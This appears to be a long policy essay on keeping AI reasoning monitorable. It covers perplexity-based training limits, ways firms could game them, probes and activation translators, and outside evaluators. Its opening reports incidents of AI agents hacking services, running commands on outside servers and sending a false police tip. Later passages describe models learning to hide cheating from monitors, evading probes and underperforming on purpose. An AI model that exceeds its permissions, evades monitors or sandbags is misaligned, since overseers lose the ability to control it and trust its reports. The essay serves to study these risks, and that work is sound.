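Legal scholars have begun to treat readable reasoning as a question of accountability. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) insist that AI should not become more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. They begin with the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, two months before the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of another organisation's test and hacked several companies.

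Courts often need to know what someone knew and intended, and the Hugging Face agents' reasoning was evidence of both. But it isn't clear what a court could do with such evidence about an AI. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, explains that the law puts duties on persons, and AI agents aren't persons, so at present they can't break the law. Any duty to keep AI reasoning readable would therefore fall on AI companies. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see a public interest in keeping it readable, because monitoring could matter more for public safety as developers use AI in higher-stakes settings.

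A law could regulate design, for example by limiting how many times a model may run its layers before it writes a token. An inspector could check that quickly, but the limit would not address any decline caused by better pretraining, and it could outlaw a design that later turned out to be safe. A law could instead require that a developer's monitors catch a certain share of planted misbehaviour. That would cover every cause of the decline and leave engineers free to choose their methods. However, firms would prepare for the test, and a monitor that catches planted sabotage may miss real sabotage. For now, a performance test is probably the better basis for a law, provided that someone other than the developer chooses what to plant.

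### A common limit based on perplexity

About six weeks after the letter, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed something close to its demands. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November, he argues that most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, and that later training mainly brings it out. New abilities have appeared as models got better at predicting text, but nobody chose them in advance or knew what prediction score would produce them.

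| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's internal code | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of written reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A recent model | Major new results in mathematics |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Expected next | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

On this account, readable reasoning depended on a certain level of pretraining. GPT-4 was capable enough to benefit from writing out its reasoning, but later models need to do so less because they are more capable.

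Pachocki expects the next step to come quickly. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began solving them one after another. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. AI would then find better ways to train AI. It would also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that this work could keep up.

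He therefore wants developers to agree on how to test models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range before anyone uses them. He also wants a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to CoT monitors. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition.

Business Standard noted that he gave neither a figure nor a date for the first limit. He also didn't say what the other measurements would be or how well a successor to CoT monitors would have to work. Whether the proposal would constrain anyone depends on these details. A limit of 0.70 could soon constrain firms, because most of the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 seems to have come in 2026. With a limit of 0.60, firms could continue for some time before they had to prove anything.

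Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. People outside the company responded more warmly than they usually do to OpenAI, mostly because it had disclosed commercially useful figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought perplexity was a natural measure for many kinds of limit. Her colleague Tenobrus, posting in a personal capacity, wasn't sure it was quite right but preferred it to compute as a measure, because AI seems to be speeding up AI research largely by making better use of the same hardware.

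### What the score misses

The easiest objection to answer concerns how models divide text into tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a fixed limit than they are.

Suppose OpenAI's model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens, with an average log-perplexity of 0.76 per token, or 190 in total. If another model predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 325 tokens, its average is 190/325, or about 0.58, so it appears to have gone far past a limit of 0.70. Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models the same score, 0.19. Several OpenAI employees answered the objection by saying such adjustments were easy. Davidmanheim still thought that a company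 making an offer in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair.

Differences in test data are harder to deal with. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so nobody else can check them, and a model trained on less code would look weaker than it is. Pachocki concedes that the code scores are a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this reason. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also says different labs' scores can't be compared directly. A neutral body could collect new text of many kinds, keep it secret, and run every developer's base model on it, which would require some trust but no new science.

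A firm could also cheat by raising its model's perplexity while hardly harming the abilities it cares about. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, thinks this must be easy. For instance, a developer could flatten a model's probabilities so that the right token gets 40 percent instead of 50 but still ranks first. Log-perplexity on such tokens would rise from 0.69 to 0.92, but the model would still choose the same token whenever it picked the most likely one. An inspector with access to the model could spot a trick that crude, but might miss a subtler one. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game.

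Perplexity also doesn't capture what happens after pretraining, including written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks it misses at least half the picture, and OpenAI's history supports him. Its models' perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set just below GPT-4's in 2023 would have allowed almost everything OpenAI released over the next three years, including its first reasoning models.

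This is a serious flaw in a limit on general ability, but it matters less for a limit meant to protect monitoring. The progress that perplexity didn't capture came largely from reasoning that overseers could read, and perplexity does track the reasoning that models do without writing it down. It doesn't track controllability, which is how well models control what they write, so the "other measurements" would have to include it.

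Another difficulty, Pachocki notes, is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of any text is unpredictable, and as models approach that floor, small improvements represent bigger gains in intelligence. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.91 to 0.85 would remove 19 percent of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence.

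Stein-Perlman objects to the whole approach because developers who stop training models beyond a limit but keep doing research would build up better algorithms that someone could steal and use at once. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to continue. He would rather cap compute or require a delay before developers use new models. Davidmanheim would stop all training until the rules were settled. Unlike a cap on training runs, a perplexity limit applies however efficiently a firm reaches the forbidden score. But Stein-Perlman is right that it doesn't restrict research, so it would work best alongside some control on compute.

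### OpenAI's statement and the replies

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI made the idea company policy. In "People must remain in control of the future", Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for the industry. The first is to set limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which society can relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

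NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the test for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability. OpenAI also said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards. This is the collective-action problem from one developer's point of view. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* adds that OpenAI still considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

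The statement went beyond Pachocki's essay in arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it, and that better alignment alone would therefore not be enough to lift the limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The statement also gave governments no particular role.

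Amodei had published the second part of his own essay a few hours earlier. He welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common scale, but wants legal limits. Under his proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Companies would have to assess alignment and monitoring whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, instead of waiting until its release. For an initial 60 to 90 days, they could not use a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Amodei argues that voluntary rules are not enough because a single firm that ignores them could endanger everyone.

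He gave no figures for his thresholds either. Anthropic did postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and move dozens of technical staff to safety work. He described both steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The firms that have answered so far agree more about the principle than about the measure. Google DeepMind researchers said, according to PYMNTS, that low perplexity doesn't prove a model is accurate. This is true but has little bearing on a limit that uses perplexity to track ability. On the day of OpenAI's statement, Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic, Google and the others to publish their scores. He noted that Anthropic preferred tests of specific capabilities but had not named a suitable one.

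Amodei's approach deals better with a firm that would gain by breaking the rules, since regulators could stop it. OpenAI's would be quicker if the firms mainly need reassurance. The firms could combine the two by publishing comparable scores now, while legislators decide what the limits should be and who enforces them. Legislation may take time because President Trump has opposed broad restrictions, although the Democrats who won control of Congress in November are expected to scrutinize AI more closely.

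### Reading the model instead of its text

Both OpenAI's limit and the Forum's advice on architecture are meant to last only until something can replace the chain of thought. If a good replacement is close, losing readable text matters much less.

The simplest candidate is a probe, which reads a model's internal numbers, or activations. While the model processes a token, one of its layers holds a list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

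*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Researchers run the model on examples they have labelled, for example as honest or deceptive, and adjust the probe's weights until *s* is high for the deceptive ones. The probe then flags anything that scores above a chosen threshold. It takes very little extra compute, because the model already computes the numbers the probe reads, and it works even if the model writes nothing.

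Probes did well in the tests on small latent-reasoning models, but frontier models are a harder case. In January, the Frontier Model Forum judged that interpretability might one day match or exceed CoT monitoring but did not yet do so. Understanding AI said in the autumn that interpretability had produced valuable insights into how models work, but few practical techniques for supervising what they do.

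One reason is the shortage of labelled examples. Frontier models seldom commit sabotage where researchers can record it, so researchers have to tell a model to misbehave and train the probe on the results. A model that deceives because someone asked it to may differ internally from one that deceives for its own reasons. And if a developer used a probe's score as a reward in training, the model might learn to think in ways the probe doesn't detect, much as models punished for writing about cheating learned to stop mentioning it.

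Other researchers try to turn a model's activations into text by giving them to a second model, which describes what they represent. In principle, this would let overseers find things they weren't looking for, which a probe can't do. But the second model may produce a fluent guess. It has learned how people usually solve similar problems, so it can describe sensible reasoning that never took place. In the same small-model tests, these descriptions were as useful as a probe in mathematics but not on common-sense questions.

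Researchers can test a translation of a model's internal numbers by changing those numbers. If the numbers are translated as "the question is about Serbia", researchers can replace them with the ones the model uses for Hungary. If the model then answers Budapest instead of Belgrade, the translation was probably right. This works for simple facts, but it is much harder for a description such as "the model is considering whether its overseers would notice", because nobody knows which numbers to substitute or exactly what should change as a result.

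Overseers can also rely more on what a model does. OpenAI's tests of Astra showed that this works much better against attacks than against deliberate underperformance, which is one of the most important things to detect before letting AI do alignment research.

All these substitutes are easier to develop while models still write out their reasoning. A team can use a probe or a translator to identify what a model was planning without access to its chain of thought, then compare the result with the chain of thought. That text is an imperfect record, but for many plans it is the best reference available. Once models stop writing out their reasoning, the team would have to check the substitute against older models and hope that it worked the same way on new ones. Work on substitutes therefore has a deadline, because people would have less reason to trust even a better monitor if it were developed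 later.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can help competitors trust each other, but they can't replace readable reasoning, since they also need something to read. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Similarly, other firms can't see from outside how many loops a model has or the code that assigns rewards. An evaluator with access to both could tell them whether a developer had kept its word.

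In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will have a team of six at the company for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their overseers, whether models have tried to do so in tests or in internal use, and whether overseers could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including anything the company's own monitors missed. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internals during training, which may provide some of the missing evidence on frontier models.

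Depending on their task, the evaluators can work with unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, which is much more access than outsiders had before. Apollo says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

It still falls well short of an employee's access. The projects are short and their scope is fixed in advance, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment than the one it will carry out. The three dismissed researchers said the arrangement made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted, and called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise.

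They have an obvious grievance, but the agreements support much of what they say about access. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and a company has good reasons to start small when showing outsiders its most valuable secrets. For an industry standard on readable reasoning, evaluators would need a narrower but firmer right than general access. They would need to be able to inspect the architecture and reward code of every new frontier model, sample its raw chains of thought, and tell the other developers whether it passed.
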